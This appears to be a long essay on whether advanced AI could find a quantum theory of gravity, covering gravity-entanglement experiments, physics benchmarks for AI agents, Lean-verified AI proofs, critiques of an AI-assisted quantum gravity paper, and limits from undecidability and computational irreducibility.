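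Marletto, Oppenheim and colleagues (2025), in *Classical gravity cannot mediate entanglement*, replied that the model doesn't produce entanglement. Under its own approximations, the energy operator is a sum V₁ + V₂, in which each part acts on one mass. The evolution therefore splits into a separate operation on each mass, and separate operations cannot entangle the masses. They traced the apparent effect to a momentum term that Aziz and Howl dropped at one step and kept at another. Even a working version would have shown matter carrying the information, with gravity only triggering the process, as a laser can in a laboratory. Schneider, Huggett and Linnemann (2025), in *A demonstration that classical gravity does not produce entanglement*, reached a similar conclusion without using the energy operator.

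*Aziz and Howl's Gravity-Induced Entanglement Channel is Essentially Classical Mechanics* (2026) adds that the model describes free particles, whereas the experiments would typically use solids. In an unpublished reply, Aziz and Howl said they had meant the model for systems such as light and cold atomic gases. For the solid particles in most of the proposals, the critics seem to have the stronger argument.

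Another classical model, by Lajos Diósi and Roger Penrose, poses a more serious problem because it allows gravity to entangle masses if their density is smeared over a large enough region. *Millimetre-scale experiments can test the quantum nature of spacetime* (Braccini, Panella and colleagues, 2026) covers a broad class of classical theories, in which change is continuous and depends only on the present state. It proves that these theories cannot entangle two masses on opposite sides of a plane unless the smearing is about as wide as the gap between them. Smearing on that scale would weaken the attraction between the masses by at least 84%, so measuring the ordinary gravitational force at the same distance, even to within only tens of percent, could rule out this classical explanation for entanglement.

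### Looking for randomness in gravity

Oppenheim's theory, in which spacetime stays classical but fluctuates at random, is open to a test that requires no entanglement. Oppenheim, Sparaciari and colleagues (2022), in *Gravitationally induced decoherence vs space-time diffusion*, proved that any memoryless theory of this kind must disturb matter in at least one of two ways. It can destroy superpositions quickly, which physicists call decoherence, or it can make the gravitational field wander, which they call diffusion. If λ is the rate of decoherence and W the strength of the wandering, then in suitable units

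λW ≥ 1

The total noise acting on the masses has the form λ + aW, where a depends on the strength of gravity and the length scale. A sum of two positive numbers is at least twice the square root of their product, so the noise cannot fall below 2√a, whatever the details of the theory.

This lets experimenters bound W from both sides. If large molecules stay in superposition for a long time, λ must be small and W correspondingly large. Precise measurements of mass and acceleration limit how large W can be. In 2022 Oppenheim and colleagues found that existing experiments had ruled out several versions of classical gravity.

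*Minimal noise in non-quantized gravity* (Fabiano, Fujita and colleagues, 2026) calculates a similar noise floor for any theory that obeys Newton's law on average and cannot entangle masses, under modest further assumptions. For two masses a millimeter apart, the floor is about 10⁻¹⁸ m/s² per √Hz. LISA Pathfinder, a European spacecraft that tracked two free-floating metal cubes, had about 1,000 times as much noise. Braccini and colleagues put the floor for LISA Pathfinder itself about 100,000 times below its sensitivity, after allowing for as much smearing as existing force measurements permit. A quieter experiment could therefore exclude a large class of classical theories without requiring a large superposition.

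Neither kind of experiment would select a theory for the Planck energy. Aspelmeyer and Carney note that a positive entanglement result would be compatible with many quantum models, including some in which gravity emerges from something else. String theory and loop quantum gravity could both be consistent with it. Observations of the early universe might reveal more, but a background of primordial gravitational waves could also have a classical explanation. The tabletop experiments can show whether gravity is quantum, but they would not answer Cowen's question.

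### How much a powerful mind could extract

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, argued in his May 2008 essay *That Alien Message* that people greatly underestimate how much a mind can learn from a little data. In its thought experiment, a huge team of physicists and cryptographers studies a transmission from space bit by bit and works out something like Galileo's law of falling bodies from one or two frames of a picture. In Yudkowsky's view, Einstein used evidence more efficiently than his colleagues but still far less efficiently than is possible.

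The arithmetic supports Yudkowsky. If each yes-or-no observation eliminates half of the remaining theories, a thousand observations can single out one theory from 2¹⁰⁰⁰, and a single webcam frame holds millions of bits. He even claimed that a superintelligence with a webcam would have thought of general relativity by the third frame of a falling apple. The computational physicist who blogs as titotal calls that passage wrong, or at least misleading.

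How much the bits help depends on what they are about. In three frames the apple falls about two centimeters, and the corrections from general relativity change that distance by less than the width of an atom. The video would therefore barely change the odds between Newton's theory and Einstein's. Yudkowsky allows for this, since he said only that general relativity would be under consideration, perhaps behind Newton's theory. His argument is quite plausible as a claim about how quickly a mind could think of the right theory, but it doesn't show that the mind could confirm the theory from the same frames.

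Einstein's own work gives the optimists better support. He started from a few facts, chiefly that all bodies fall at the same rate and that nothing travels faster than light, and took about eight years to reach the final equations. An earlier version, from 1913, accounted for only 18 of the 43 arcseconds of unexplained drift in Mercury's orbit each century. Farmer emphasizes that the 1915 theory accounted for all 43 with nothing adjusted to fit. It also predicted that the Sun would bend starlight by twice the Newtonian estimate, which astronomers checked during the 1919 eclipse.

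Astronomers had known for decades that Mercury's orbit departed from Newton's predictions, so Einstein could test his equations against the discrepancy. Physicists working on quantum gravity have no comparable discrepancy. Aspelmeyer and Carney state that no experimental result currently requires a quantum theory of gravity to explain it. However, physicists had known for more than two centuries that gravity accelerates all bodies equally before Einstein saw what this implied. Some equally familiar fact might be the clue to quantum gravity, and a superintelligence would be well placed to notice it.

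Consistency can also eliminate theories without new data. In the 1960s Steven Weinberg showed that a massless particle with the graviton's spin must act on all forms of energy equally, which leads to general relativity at low energies. The physics blog 4gravitons, reporting on a 2026 conference, describes "positivity constraints", restrictions that come from how a theory must behave at high energies. Physicists have used them to argue against theories in which the graviton has mass. Under Bayes' rule, an inconsistent theory has starting odds of zero.

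If only one theory survived consistency checks, reasoning might be enough, provided that nature has a single consistent theory at all. So far, these checks have left more than one candidate. In *Postquantum gravity* (2026), Oppenheim reports that his classical theory now has a form that respects Einstein's symmetry between coordinate systems. Without matter, it is also formally renormalizable, which ordinary quantized general relativity is not. Nobody has shown that the complete theory is consistent, but those old objections no longer rule it out. An AI could take these checks much further than physicists have, and might find fatal flaws in most of the candidates.

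A capable AI could also find cheaper experiments. Pikovski's group shrank the proposed graviton detector from the size of a planet to the size of a laboratory by reconsidering what should absorb the graviton. Braccini and colleagues found that a rough measurement of force could close a loophole in a delicate quantum experiment. Both ideas came from calculation, and a system that produced hundreds like them would make evidence much less scarce. This is probably the best reply to Cowen, because on this view intelligence can increase the supply of data. But someone still has to build the apparatus and wait for the result, and no known design gets close to the Planck energy.

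### Slow experiments in medicine and economics

In most other fields, researchers can get the evidence, but only slowly. Suppose a new drug reduces deaths over five years from 10% to 9%. A conventional trial needs about 27,000 patients for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and it takes five years however quickly an AI designed the drug. A better model of the disease might help researchers identify the patients who benefit most, or find an early blood marker that predicts survival, so that the trial could be smaller or shorter. They would still have to check the marker against actual deaths at least once. In the Sana interview, Cowen expected AI to produce more biological ideas than anyone could test. He still expected that within about 40 years medicine would cure nearly everything that kills people, so he regarded this bottleneck as a delay.

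Macroeconomists have less evidence. The United States has had only about a dozen recessions since 1948, each with different causes and policies, and no central bank can rerun one with a different interest rate. Economists can compare countries and look for historical accidents that resemble experiments, and an AI could do this far more thoroughly. But many theories with several adjustable parts can fit a dozen recessions, and the economy may have changed by the next recession.

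Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, extends this argument to practical skills. AI developers hope to make models that learn more from each example, but Reed points out that even an enormous improvement is useless when there are no relevant examples. For most work, he argues, the written record contains advice and commentary but not the steps of the work itself, so a model has to try the job in the real world to get good at it. He overstates this a little, since people transfer skills between jobs and models may too. A system that millions of people use would also collect such experience quickly. But to learn which of two operations a surgeon should choose, it would still have to wait to see how the patients fared.

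## What AI has solved, and how answers are checked

In 2024 Cowen doubted that models beyond something like GPT-5.5 would unite general relativity and quantum mechanics just by being smarter. Such models now exist. In mathematics they have settled questions that people had failed to answer for more than a century. In theoretical physics they calculate as well as the best specialists, but *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) observed in October that AI agents working alone had not yet made a notable breakthrough. Much of the difference between the two fields probably comes from how quickly and surely people can check an answer.

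### Fifty unpublished calculations

Around May 2026, Suvrat Raju, a theoretical physicist at the International Centre for Theoretical Sciences in Bengaluru, gave a leading model a problem he had solved but never published. The model got it wrong, but Kagan-Kans reports that it did well enough that Raju wanted a proper test. He and his colleagues asked specialists for the hardest problems they could supply. Each problem had to relate to current research and have a known answer that was easy to check, hard to guess and absent from the literature. Contributors sometimes took a problem from their private notes, but more often they changed a calculation from a recent paper so that the published answer no longer applied.

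One problem is to find the Page time of a certain black hole, roughly when its radiation begins to carry information back out. An earlier paper had solved a five-dimensional version. A solver has to find that paper, rework its equations for four dimensions, and solve them numerically even though they are ill-behaved at the endpoints. Raju, who had helped write the earlier paper, needed about a day. Two of the weaker models used the five-dimensional formulas unchanged.

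The team gave the 50 problems numerical answers so that a program could grade them. It ran each agent once with web search and once without, and gave no hints.

| Model | Correct, with search | Correct, without search | Cost per problem with search, at list prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 | $2.33 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 | $4.81 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 | $1.90 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 | $0.75 |
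| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 | $6.23 |

Astra initially scored nearly 90%. When the team checked the apparent mistakes, it found subtle errors in the experts' solutions, and once the experts had corrected them, Astra's answers matched. Andreas Karch of the University of Texas at Austin, who had written one of the faulty solutions, told Kagan-Kans that he now has Astra check one of his old papers a day and that it nearly always finds something. With web search, Astra missed only one problem, which was to find a differential equation that produces a given curve. The solution depends partly on a play on the wording, and no model found it.

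The regrading slightly favors Astra, because a mistake that Astra and an expert both made would have gone unnoticed. Each agent ran only once, so the gap between the top two models could easily be due to chance. Neither problem undermines the main result. The models did only slightly worse without the web, which is striking because many of the problems need formulas from specialized papers. Chandra and colleagues infer that the models have memorized much of the physics literature.

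These scores are hard to reconcile with the idea that extra intelligence no longer helps in physics. Leading models solved about 60% of the problems in preliminary results that Raju presented in September, and Astra scored close to the maximum a few weeks later. But the test covers only the last stage of research, after someone has chosen the theory, the question and the calculation. Chandra and colleagues describe the problems as "turn-the-crank" work, in which known techniques extend a known result, and they advised contributors to publish anything important instead of donating it. In the team's experience, current agents are poor at replacing a problem that is too hard with an easier, equally interesting one, and when asked to invent problems they dwell on details that people find dull. The team could not quantify this and admits that others may have had different experiences.

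*PHYRD* (2026), a benchmark with 63 problems about reproducing physics results and 43 about extending them, offers some independent support. Giving models tools greatly reduced their calculation errors on the extension problems but left conceptual errors at about the same level. *OpenProblemBench* (2026) uses 82 unsolved problems from mathematics and theoretical physics, but includes only those whose proposed solutions are fairly easy to check. Any automatic test has to favor problems with checkable answers, so benchmarks probably overstate how well AI does in physics as a whole.

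### Proofs that a computer can check

In formal verification, a computer program checks every step of a proof. Most mathematicians who do this use Lean. A person or an AI writes the theorem and its proof in Lean's precise language, and a small core program, the kernel, confirms that each step follows from the axioms, definitions and earlier results.

An exact checker is especially valuable to a system that guesses a lot. Suppose a model finds a right answer in a fraction p of its attempts, and a checker accepts every right answer but also accepts a fraction f of the wrong ones. The share of accepted answers that are right is

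p / (p + (1 − p)f)

Suppose a model succeeds once in 1,000 attempts. If the checker never errs, every accepted answer is right, and the developer only has to pay for enough attempts. If the checker wrongly accepts 5% of bad answers, only about 2% of accepted answers are right. Developers can also train models on answers that pass an exact check. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson gave this as the reason AI advanced first in mathematics and programming, according to Huxiu's *数学已被AI 攻陷，物理学还能撑多久？* (2026), a Chinese article that draws on Kagan-Kans's interviews.

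The most famous result to pass such a check is the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859. It concerns the function

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

which mathematicians extend to complex numbers s where the sum itself doesn't converge. The function equals zero at the negative even numbers. The hypothesis is that every other zero has real part 1/2. This puts a tight limit on how irregular the prime numbers can be. If π(x) is the number of primes up to x, and li(x) is the integral of 1/ln t from 0 to x, the hypothesis implies that

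|π(x) − li(x)| < √x ln x / 8π

for every x above 2,657. For x = 1,000,000 the integral gives about 78,628, and there are 78,498 primes. The difference of 130 is well within the limit of about 550. The primes look haphazard one at a time, but a short formula describes them very well in bulk.

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis and of a generalization of it. He had found the proof over months of work with Claude. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, so Alpöge released only the Lean code, about 17 million lines.

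Volunteers checked the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis within a day. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, explains that experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Dozens of people compiled the code, and two separate tools confirmed that it proved exactly that statement. Several independently written checkers then accepted the proof. Two of these checkers have been formally proved never to accept a false proof, provided that set theory is sound. In a further check, Rubinstein found that the theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026).

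A 940-page proof by Alessandro Masullo, written without AI, appeared on the same day. According to Torres, another mathematician had been reading it for months. About eight hours after its release, several people had found problems in it with AI models. So AI can also speed up the checking of ordinary written arguments, though without the certainty that Lean gives.

Lean verifies only the exact statement in the code. Torres describes work by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen showing that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's September 2026 result on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow does not match the written proof. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that critics also disputed whether the formal statement captured the informal one. Much of the effort in checking an AI proof about the strong nuclear force went into the same kind of question.

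### Proving that a known theory exists

In 1954 Chen-Ning Yang and Robert Mills proposed the type of theory that physicists now use for the strong force. The pure version describes gluons, which carry the force, and leaves out quarks. Physicists had calculated with such theories for decades and experiments agreed with them, but nobody had proved that the equations define a consistent quantum theory in continuous four-dimensional spacetime. Physicists can calculate on a grid of points, for example, but someone then has to prove that the results converge to sensible values as the spacing shrinks to zero.

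In October 2026, OpenAI announced an AI proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists. A committee of five experts, led by the Nobel laureate physicist David Gross, examined it. The written proof runs to 1,147 pages, but Lean could confirm the logic, so the committee concentrated on whether the formal statements meant what they should. In early November, Douglas, Gross and colleagues (2026) described in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* how they had compared the definitions in the code with the standard ones in physics and mathematics. On November 25, Douglas and colleagues reported that OpenAI's formal theorem had at first been slightly too weak to show that the theory was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the submission passed them. The committee also found that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier work on which the construction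 rests.

This solves half of one of the Millennium problems. The other half, the mass gap, requires proving that there is a number Δ > 0 such that every state of the theory other than the vacuum has energy of at least Δ. Gluons have no mass in the equations, yet every particle they form should have some. Huxiu reported on November 30 that this half was still open, and a day later Antipov (2026), in *Теория Янга — Миллса простыми словами*, described a million-dollar puzzle as unsolved. The committee has released the rest of OpenAI's material without assessing it. According to KITP's *Statement by the Yang-Mills Working Group*, the wider result also concerns the theory with quarks and ways of completing the Standard Model of particle physics.

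Most physicists reacted calmly because they had long assumed that the theory existed. Karch joked that the proof tidied things up for people who are fussy about mathematics, and that no physicist cared. That was a little unfair, since an attempt to prove existence could have failed. But the result is weak evidence about Cowen's example. The theory had been written down 70 years earlier and supported by experiments, so the AI model had a definite theory to work on. For quantum gravity at the Planck energy, physicists don't agree on which theory to prove things about.

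### A quantum gravity paper written with GPT-6 Astra

On November 25, Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, a physicist at Stanford, posted a paper proposing a quantum theory of gravity. Faisal (2026), in *GPT-6 Astra Helped Write a Quantum Gravity Theory*, writes that Chandrasekaran also works on OpenAI's reasoning team, and that he worked for months with Astra, using some 400 million tokens (units of text), to develop several of the calculations and proofs. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman shared the paper, and it spread widely.

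*An algebraic quantization of gravity from the null cone* (Chandrasekaran, 2026) starts with a causal diamond, the set of events that can receive a signal from one event and send one to a later event. Two cones of light rays form its boundary. One spreads out from the first event, the other converges on the second, and they meet at a surface called the corner.

Some of Einstein's equations are constraints, which restrict the state of the gravitational field at any one time. Chandrasekaran solves them in the classical theory, before quantization, whereas imposing them afterward leads to the equation HΨ = 0 and the problem of time. On a cone of light rays, the constraints become ordinary differential equations with exact solutions. These solutions leave some data free to choose, mainly the two polarizations of the gravitational waves crossing the cone and the geometry of the corner. Chandrasekaran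 turns this data into quantum operators without first picking a background spacetime.

The boldest claim is about the infinities in quantized gravity. When physicists expand the theory in powers of Newton's constant, they find an infinity at two loops. Chandrasekaran doesn't use this expansion, and argues that gravity's tendency to focus light rays keeps the results finite even for arbitrarily short waves.

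The next step is to limit the size of the diamond. A "clock" measures how far the rays travel, in a suitable sense, before they reach the corner. Gravitational waves slow the spreading of the rays, which then take longer to reach a given area. If the clock reading is at most ℓ, the area A of the corner satisfies

A ≤ 4πℓ²/(1 − ε)²

where ε reflects a small piece cut off at the tip of the cone. Without that piece, the limit is simply the area of a sphere of radius ℓ. Chandrasekaran argues that a diamond of limited size therefore has only finitely many independent quantum states. From this the paper derives the standard formula for the entropy of a black hole, A/(4Għ) in units where c and Boltzmann's constant equal 1, and then recovers Einstein's equations approximately at low energy.

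Oppenheim, who works on a rival theory, responded the next day. He thinks the classical part is sound but objects to getting a quantum theory by converting a classical one. The order of multiplication can matter in quantum physics but not in classical physics, so one classical theory may lead to several quantum ones. Nothing guarantees that any of them reduces to general relativity for large objects. Solving the constraints before quantizing involves a further choice. Oppenheim expects the result to depend on that choice, and thinks it may differ from the result of imposing the constraints after quantization. The paper does not include a check of whether the two results agree.

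Oppenheim also had a group of Claude agents list the known obstacles to this kind of program. They found 21 and judged that the paper solves one minor obstacle, sidesteps seven, assumes away six and doesn't mention the other seven. He hadn't verified every detail but knew the subject well enough to be confident that the paper had not established its claims.

He proposed three quick tests for future papers. A theory should get the right black hole entropy by counting microscopic states. It should have the symmetry of general relativity, whose laws take the same form in every coordinate system. And it should reduce to general relativity in the classical limit. In his view, Chandrasekaran's paper fails all three. It gets the entropy from an older argument without counting states, it imposes the symmetry as an axiom without showing that any theory satisfies its axioms, and its classical limit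 depends on an energy operator that it never constructs.

A more detailed reply, *Comment on "An algebraic quantization of gravity from the null cone"* (Mogni, 2026), followed on November 29 and examined the clock. The limit on the corner's area requires that focusing never be negative, and Chandrasekaran orders the operators to ensure this. But that ordering keeps the fluctuations that quantum fields have even in a vacuum. For waves confined to a stretch of length h along a ray, the uncertainty principle makes the focusing at least some constant divided by h. Including ever shorter stretches makes this minimum grow without limit in every possible state. The clock then exceeds any fixed ℓ, and the diamond has no states left.

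Mogni proved this in a simplified version, with weak waves and a round corner of fixed area, but did not settle whether the full theory has the same problem. Subtracting the vacuum fluctuations would remove the problem but could make the focusing negative, and then the area limit would no longer follow. Mogni also found that the argument for finitely many states relies on a sum that is finite only if the number of states is already finite. Oppenheim had noticed essentially the same circularity.

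The critics have the stronger case. Chandrasekaran may be able to repair the construction, but it is not currently a quantum theory of gravity. Its failure is weak evidence about whether such a theory exists or what a better model could find. It is more informative that the paper was harder to check than the Riemann hypothesis proof. Volunteers settled whether that 17-million-line proof was correct in a day. Oppenheim raised serious objections to the 83-page physics paper just as quickly, but Mogni's closer study three days later still left open whether the central idea might work in the full theory.

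### What a proof checker cannot supply

Oppenheim says that physics has nothing like Lean, though much of a physical theory is mathematics, and Lean could in principle check Mogni's theorem or a proof that a theory has the right symmetry. Before Lean could check a quantum theory of gravity, physicists would have to agree on what counts as one. Daniel Harlow of MIT told Kagan-Kans that nobody can produce a machine-checked certificate for such a theory because the rules are so unclear. Even for Yang–Mills theory, which had accepted definitions to check against, the first formal theorem was too weak.

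Even if the rules were clear, we would still have to find out whether nature follows them. String theory, for example, allows about 10⁵⁰⁰ kinds of universe, by a common estimate that Huxiu cites, and nobody knows whether ours is among them. Lean would accept a valid proof about any of these universes. Oppenheim's tests have a similar limitation because they compare a new theory with older theory. Nobody has measured the entropy of a black hole, and more than one candidate theory could pass all three tests.

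Engineers also check a theory when they use it every day. Transistors depend on quantum mechanics, and satellite navigation depends on general relativity. 4 gravitons' *The Timeline for Replacing Theorists Is Not Technological* points out that a deeper theory would matter only at very high energies, so it could not become "obviously successful" in this way until someone routinely worked at those energies. Karch likewise thinks quantum gravity has plenty of ideas but lacks experiments.

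Matthew Schwartz of Harvard is more optimistic. He had about 20 research sessions running during one interview, each with 10 to 20 agents, and he expects AI to write whole papers on its own by the summer of 2027, including most of the creative steps. Some physicists Aaronson knows think their field is only 6 to 12 months behind mathematics. They may well be right about producing theories, but physicists may still not be able to tell which ones are true, and more papers could make that harder. Submissions in high-energy theory rose about 30% in the first ten months of 2026, after two decades in which they never grew more than 8% in a year. Schwartz thinks the science in many badly written papers is probably solid, but nobody can read them all. Even if reviewers accept only a small share of wrong papers, a large increase in output could leave physicists with many more false results to sort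 out.

### Correct answers that people cannot follow

Schwartz also expects that a year after AI starts writing papers alone, physicists will no longer understand what it is doing. Carter's *The Legibility Problem* is named for the risk that AI will express its discoveries in concepts people do not share. "Legible" in this sense means understandable to people, which is different from the world having a short description. A superintelligence could understand something that no human could follow, so human confusion is not evidence of a limit on what it could learn.

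The Riemann proof is already hard to follow. Rubinstein has written a 265-page guide with help from AI models, but the draft of November 22 still reduces the hypothesis to thirteen others and proves none of them outright. Some of the difficulty was unnecessary, though. On November 25 Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines that proves the same theorems, and six kernels accepted it. The proof shrank by a factor of more than 200 in five days. The length of an AI's first answer is evidently a poor guide to how short it could be, and AI systems may be good at shortening it.

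People can use a discovery they don't understand if they have another way to check it. Carter argues that they can't put discoveries to use without interpreting them, but his own examples suggest that this is too strong. Chess players trust engines whose moves they can't explain, because the engines win. Doctors have prescribed the diabetes drug metformin for decades without fully knowing how it works, because patients improve. In mathematics, a proof assistant's kernel can check a proof that people don't understand.

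Quantum gravity currently has no such check, so human understanding matters much more there. Oppenheim and Mogni found the gaps in Chandrasekaran's paper by following the argument. Other AI models could do some of this work, as Oppenheim's Claude agents did, but models trained on the same literature may miss the same errors. If a future system produced a theory that no physicist could follow, physicists would have to judge it mainly by the system's record on questions with checkable answers.

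## Problems with no solution or no short cut

Cowen's remark that some of the Millennium problems may not be solvable can be made mathematically precise. A question can have a definite answer that a particular method will never reach, however long it runs. Other questions can be answered by a simple method, but it would take longer than the age of the universe. These limits apply to every reasoner, human or artificial, but they rule out much less than people tend to assume.

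### Halting and incompleteness

A program that counts down from ten soon stops, while one that keeps adding 1 runs forever. The halting problem is to determine, for any program and any input, whether the program eventually stops. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program gets this right in every case. If some program H did, we could use it to write a program D, which takes the code of any program P and runs H to find out whether P stops when given its own code as input. D then loops forever if H prints "stops", and stops if H prints "runs forever". When D is given its own code, it does the opposite of what H's output says it will do, so H is wrong about D, and no program like H can exist.

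Turing's proof constructs a different program for each candidate H, one that H fails on. It doesn't identify a program whose behavior must stay unknown, and an H that sometimes printed "don't know" could still be right about a great many programs. For example, a short program can test a certain inequality about the divisors of 1, 2, 3 and so on, and stop only if it finds a violation, which would disprove the Riemann hypothesis. Until November 2026 nobody knew whether that program would ever stop. We now know that it won't, although the halting problem is still undecidable.

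Kurt Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, from 1931, applies to formal systems, which consist of axioms and rules for deriving theorems from them. *Spacetime singularities and incompleteness* (2026) gives three conditions for the theorem: an algorithm can list all the system's theorems, the system is consistent (nobody can derive a contradiction in it), and it can express elementary arithmetic. The language of any such system contains a statement that is true of the ordinary whole numbers but cannot be proved in the system.

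This follows quickly from Turing's result. Suppose a system that met these conditions could prove, for every program that runs forever, that it never stops. We could then solve the halting problem by running a program while listing the system's theorems, until either the program stopped or a proof turned up that it never would. Since no method can solve the halting problem, at least one program must run forever without the system being able to prove it.

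This gap is specific to one system. Mathematicians can add the missing truth as a new axiom, but the larger system will have a gap somewhere else. Gödel's example was an artificial statement that encodes its own unprovability. A more natural example is the continuum hypothesis, a claim about the sizes of infinite sets, which the standard axioms of mathematics neither prove nor refute. No known prediction in physics depends on it. The standard axioms might also neither prove nor refute one of the Millennium problems, so Cowen's suspicion was reasonable. But Gödel's theorem gives no reason to suspect any particular one, and the Riemann hypothesis turned out to have a proof.

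### The spectral gap

Undecidability also occurs in a standard problem about matter, that of determining whether a material has a spectral gap. Physicists often model a material as a grid of quantum particles, each interacting with its neighbors. The spectral gap is the energy needed to lift the whole grid from its lowest energy level to the next. In a gapped material, this energy stays above some fixed positive amount however large the grid becomes. In a gapless one, a large grid has a continuous range of energies starting at the lowest. The difference determines much of how the material behaves at low temperatures. The unsolved mass gap problem in Yang–Mills theory is a similar question about particle physics.

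Cubitt, Perez-Garcia and Wolf (2015) proved in *Undecidability of the Spectral Gap* that no algorithm can determine, for every model of a quantum material, whether it has a spectral gap. They constructed a family of interactions on a square grid, one for each whole number n. If a certain general-purpose computer halts on input n, the material has a gap of at least 1, in units of the interaction strength. If the computer never halts, the material has no gap. An algorithm that could always determine whether there is a gap would therefore solve the halting problem.

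The construction makes the material's lowest-energy state contain the whole history of a computation, with all its steps in superposition. The exact strength of an interaction encodes the number n, and the first part of the computation reads out its digits. Reaching the halting step adds a little energy. In a single computation this added energy shrinks toward zero as the grid grows, so Cubitt and colleagues had to amplify it. They used a pattern of tiles that never repeats and contains squares of ever larger sizes, and ran a copy of the computation along an edge of each square. The number of squares large enough for the computation to finish grows with the area of the grid, so the small energies add up.

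In simulations, some of these materials look gapless at every size the physicist tries, but at some larger size a gap of 1 suddenly opens. No program can calculate that size for every material in the family.

The result has important limits, most of which Cubitt and colleagues pointed out. The grid has to be infinite, the interactions are highly artificial, and each particle needs an enormous number of possible states. They also proved that for some individual models the usual axioms of mathematics do not settle whether there is a gap, but they could not identify such a model or show that any famous open problem is of this kind. A computer can calculate the energies of any finite set of particles, and *Undecidable problems in quantum field theory* (2022) mentions an objection that this makes the result meaningless. The objection goes too far, because physicists use infinite grids to predict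 how large samples behave. But every real sample is finite, so a superintelligence wouldn't have to solve the halting problem to learn about one.

A version for one-dimensional chains of particles is extremely fragile. Markers divide the chain into segments, each with its own copy of the computation. The energy cost of a marker almost exactly cancels the energy that a segment gains from it, and the small bonus left over favors the right segments. For a segment of length w this bonus is at most about 1/2^(2^w), which is already below 10⁻³⁰⁸ for a length of only 10. *Instability of the undecidable behavior of the spectral gap in 1D* (Castilla-Castellano and Lucia, 2026) adds an arbitrarily small energy penalty to each marker. Beyond some length the penalty outweighs the bonus, so computations that need a longer segment to halt no longer affect the gap, and a finite calculation can determine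 whether a gap exists. No real material has interactions accurate to 308 decimal places. The two-dimensional version may be sturdier, because its pattern of tiles is much more rigid.

### Undecidability and a theory of everything

Faizal, Krauss and two colleagues (2025) drew a much larger conclusion from results like these in *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything*. They treat a future theory of quantum gravity as a formal system, with axioms that a program could list and mechanical rules for calculating. The theory must be consistent and include arithmetic. By Gödel's theorem, its language will then contain true statements that the theory cannot prove, and they identify these with physical facts, such as the exact microscopic state of a particular black hole. They conclude that a complete theory needs "non-algorithmic understanding", which they represent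 with an extra collection of truths that no program could list. They also infer that the universe cannot be a computer simulation.

If Gödel's theorem extends to physical facts, no AI that runs on a computer could derive everything that is true about the physical world, even with perfect laws and unlimited time. But the argument for extending it is weak. The theorem provides a true but unprovable statement about whole numbers. It doesn't imply that the statement describes a black hole, or that any event depends on it.

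*Provability vs. Execution* (Redden, 2025) makes this objection using John Conway's Game of Life, which is played on a grid of cells. A live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbors are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. A working computer can be built out of these cells, so no program can tell for every starting pattern whether it will ever settle down. A laptop can still run the game easily, because each step depends only on the rules and the present grid. A universe could likewise follow computable laws even if some facts about its long-term future could not be proved. The argument against simulation works only if getting from one moment to the next requires solving an undecidable problem, and we have no evidence that it does.

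The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder, whom Skeptophilia's *The incomplete algorithm* (2025) quotes at length, objected that Faizal and colleagues assume what they set out to prove. Nobody has measured a quantity that is provably uncomputable. The known examples of such quantities all involve something infinite, such as infinitely many atoms. One is the spectral gap, which Faizal and colleagues cite in support of their view.

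Faizal and colleagues also misuse a theorem by Gregory Chaitin. Chaitin proved that every consistent system of this kind has a limit L, and that the system cannot prove that any specific string has a Kolmogorov complexity greater than L. They wrongly take this to mean that the system cannot settle any statement that is itself more complex than some limit. Let N be a typical number with a billion digits. The statement N = N has no short description, because N has none, but it is trivial to prove.

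In January, Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2026) published a reply to a different criticism. The philosopher John Lucas and the physicist Roger Penrose had argued that people can see the truth of Gödel's statements even though a machine cannot prove them. Critics replied that human reasoning might be inconsistent, in which case Gödel's theorem would not apply to it. Faizal, Krauss and colleagues answer that their own argument is about nature, which cannot be inconsistent, rather than human minds. This answers the criticism, but they simply assert that nature contains truths beyond any algorithm, which Redden and Hossenfelder dispute. They also take no position on whether people can grasp such truths, so even if their argument succeeded, it wouldn't show that human physicists have an advantage over an AI.

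*Discussion on Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything* accepts much of the original argument but recommends giving up the demand that a theory be complete. This seems right, because physicists have never required a theory to prove every truth that its language can express. An older essay, *Goedel and Physics*, distinguishes failing to find a law of nature from failing to carry out a particular calculation with it, and places the known undecidable examples in the second category. In *Gödel's undecidability theorems and the search for a theory of everything*, Kiefer (2023) reached a narrower conclusion that bears on Cowen's doubt about a "final layer". He argued that physicists could never establish that they had reached the last theory, except perhaps if space and time come in smallest units. But a system could find and use the right theory without being able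 to confirm that no deeper one exists.

### When the only way to find out is to run it

Stephen Wolfram developed the idea of computational irreducibility in the 1980s while studying rows of black and white cells that change step by step according to a simple rule. In Rule 90, a cell becomes black if exactly one of its two neighbors was black. If the row starts with a single black cell, you can work out its later colors without running the rule. After t steps, the colors follow the binomial coefficients C(t, k), with black for the odd ones. C(t, k) is odd exactly when every 1 in the binary form of k lines up with a 1 in the binary form of t, so you can find a cell's color a million steps ahead by comparing two numbers of about 20 binary digits.

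In Rule 30, a cell whose left neighbor was white becomes black if it or its right neighbor was black. A cell whose left neighbor was black becomes black only if it and its right neighbor were both white. If we start again from a single black cell and write 1 for black and 0 for white, the center cell's colors are 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0 and so on, with no obvious pattern. Wolfram expects that there is no way to find the millionth color much faster than by running the rule.

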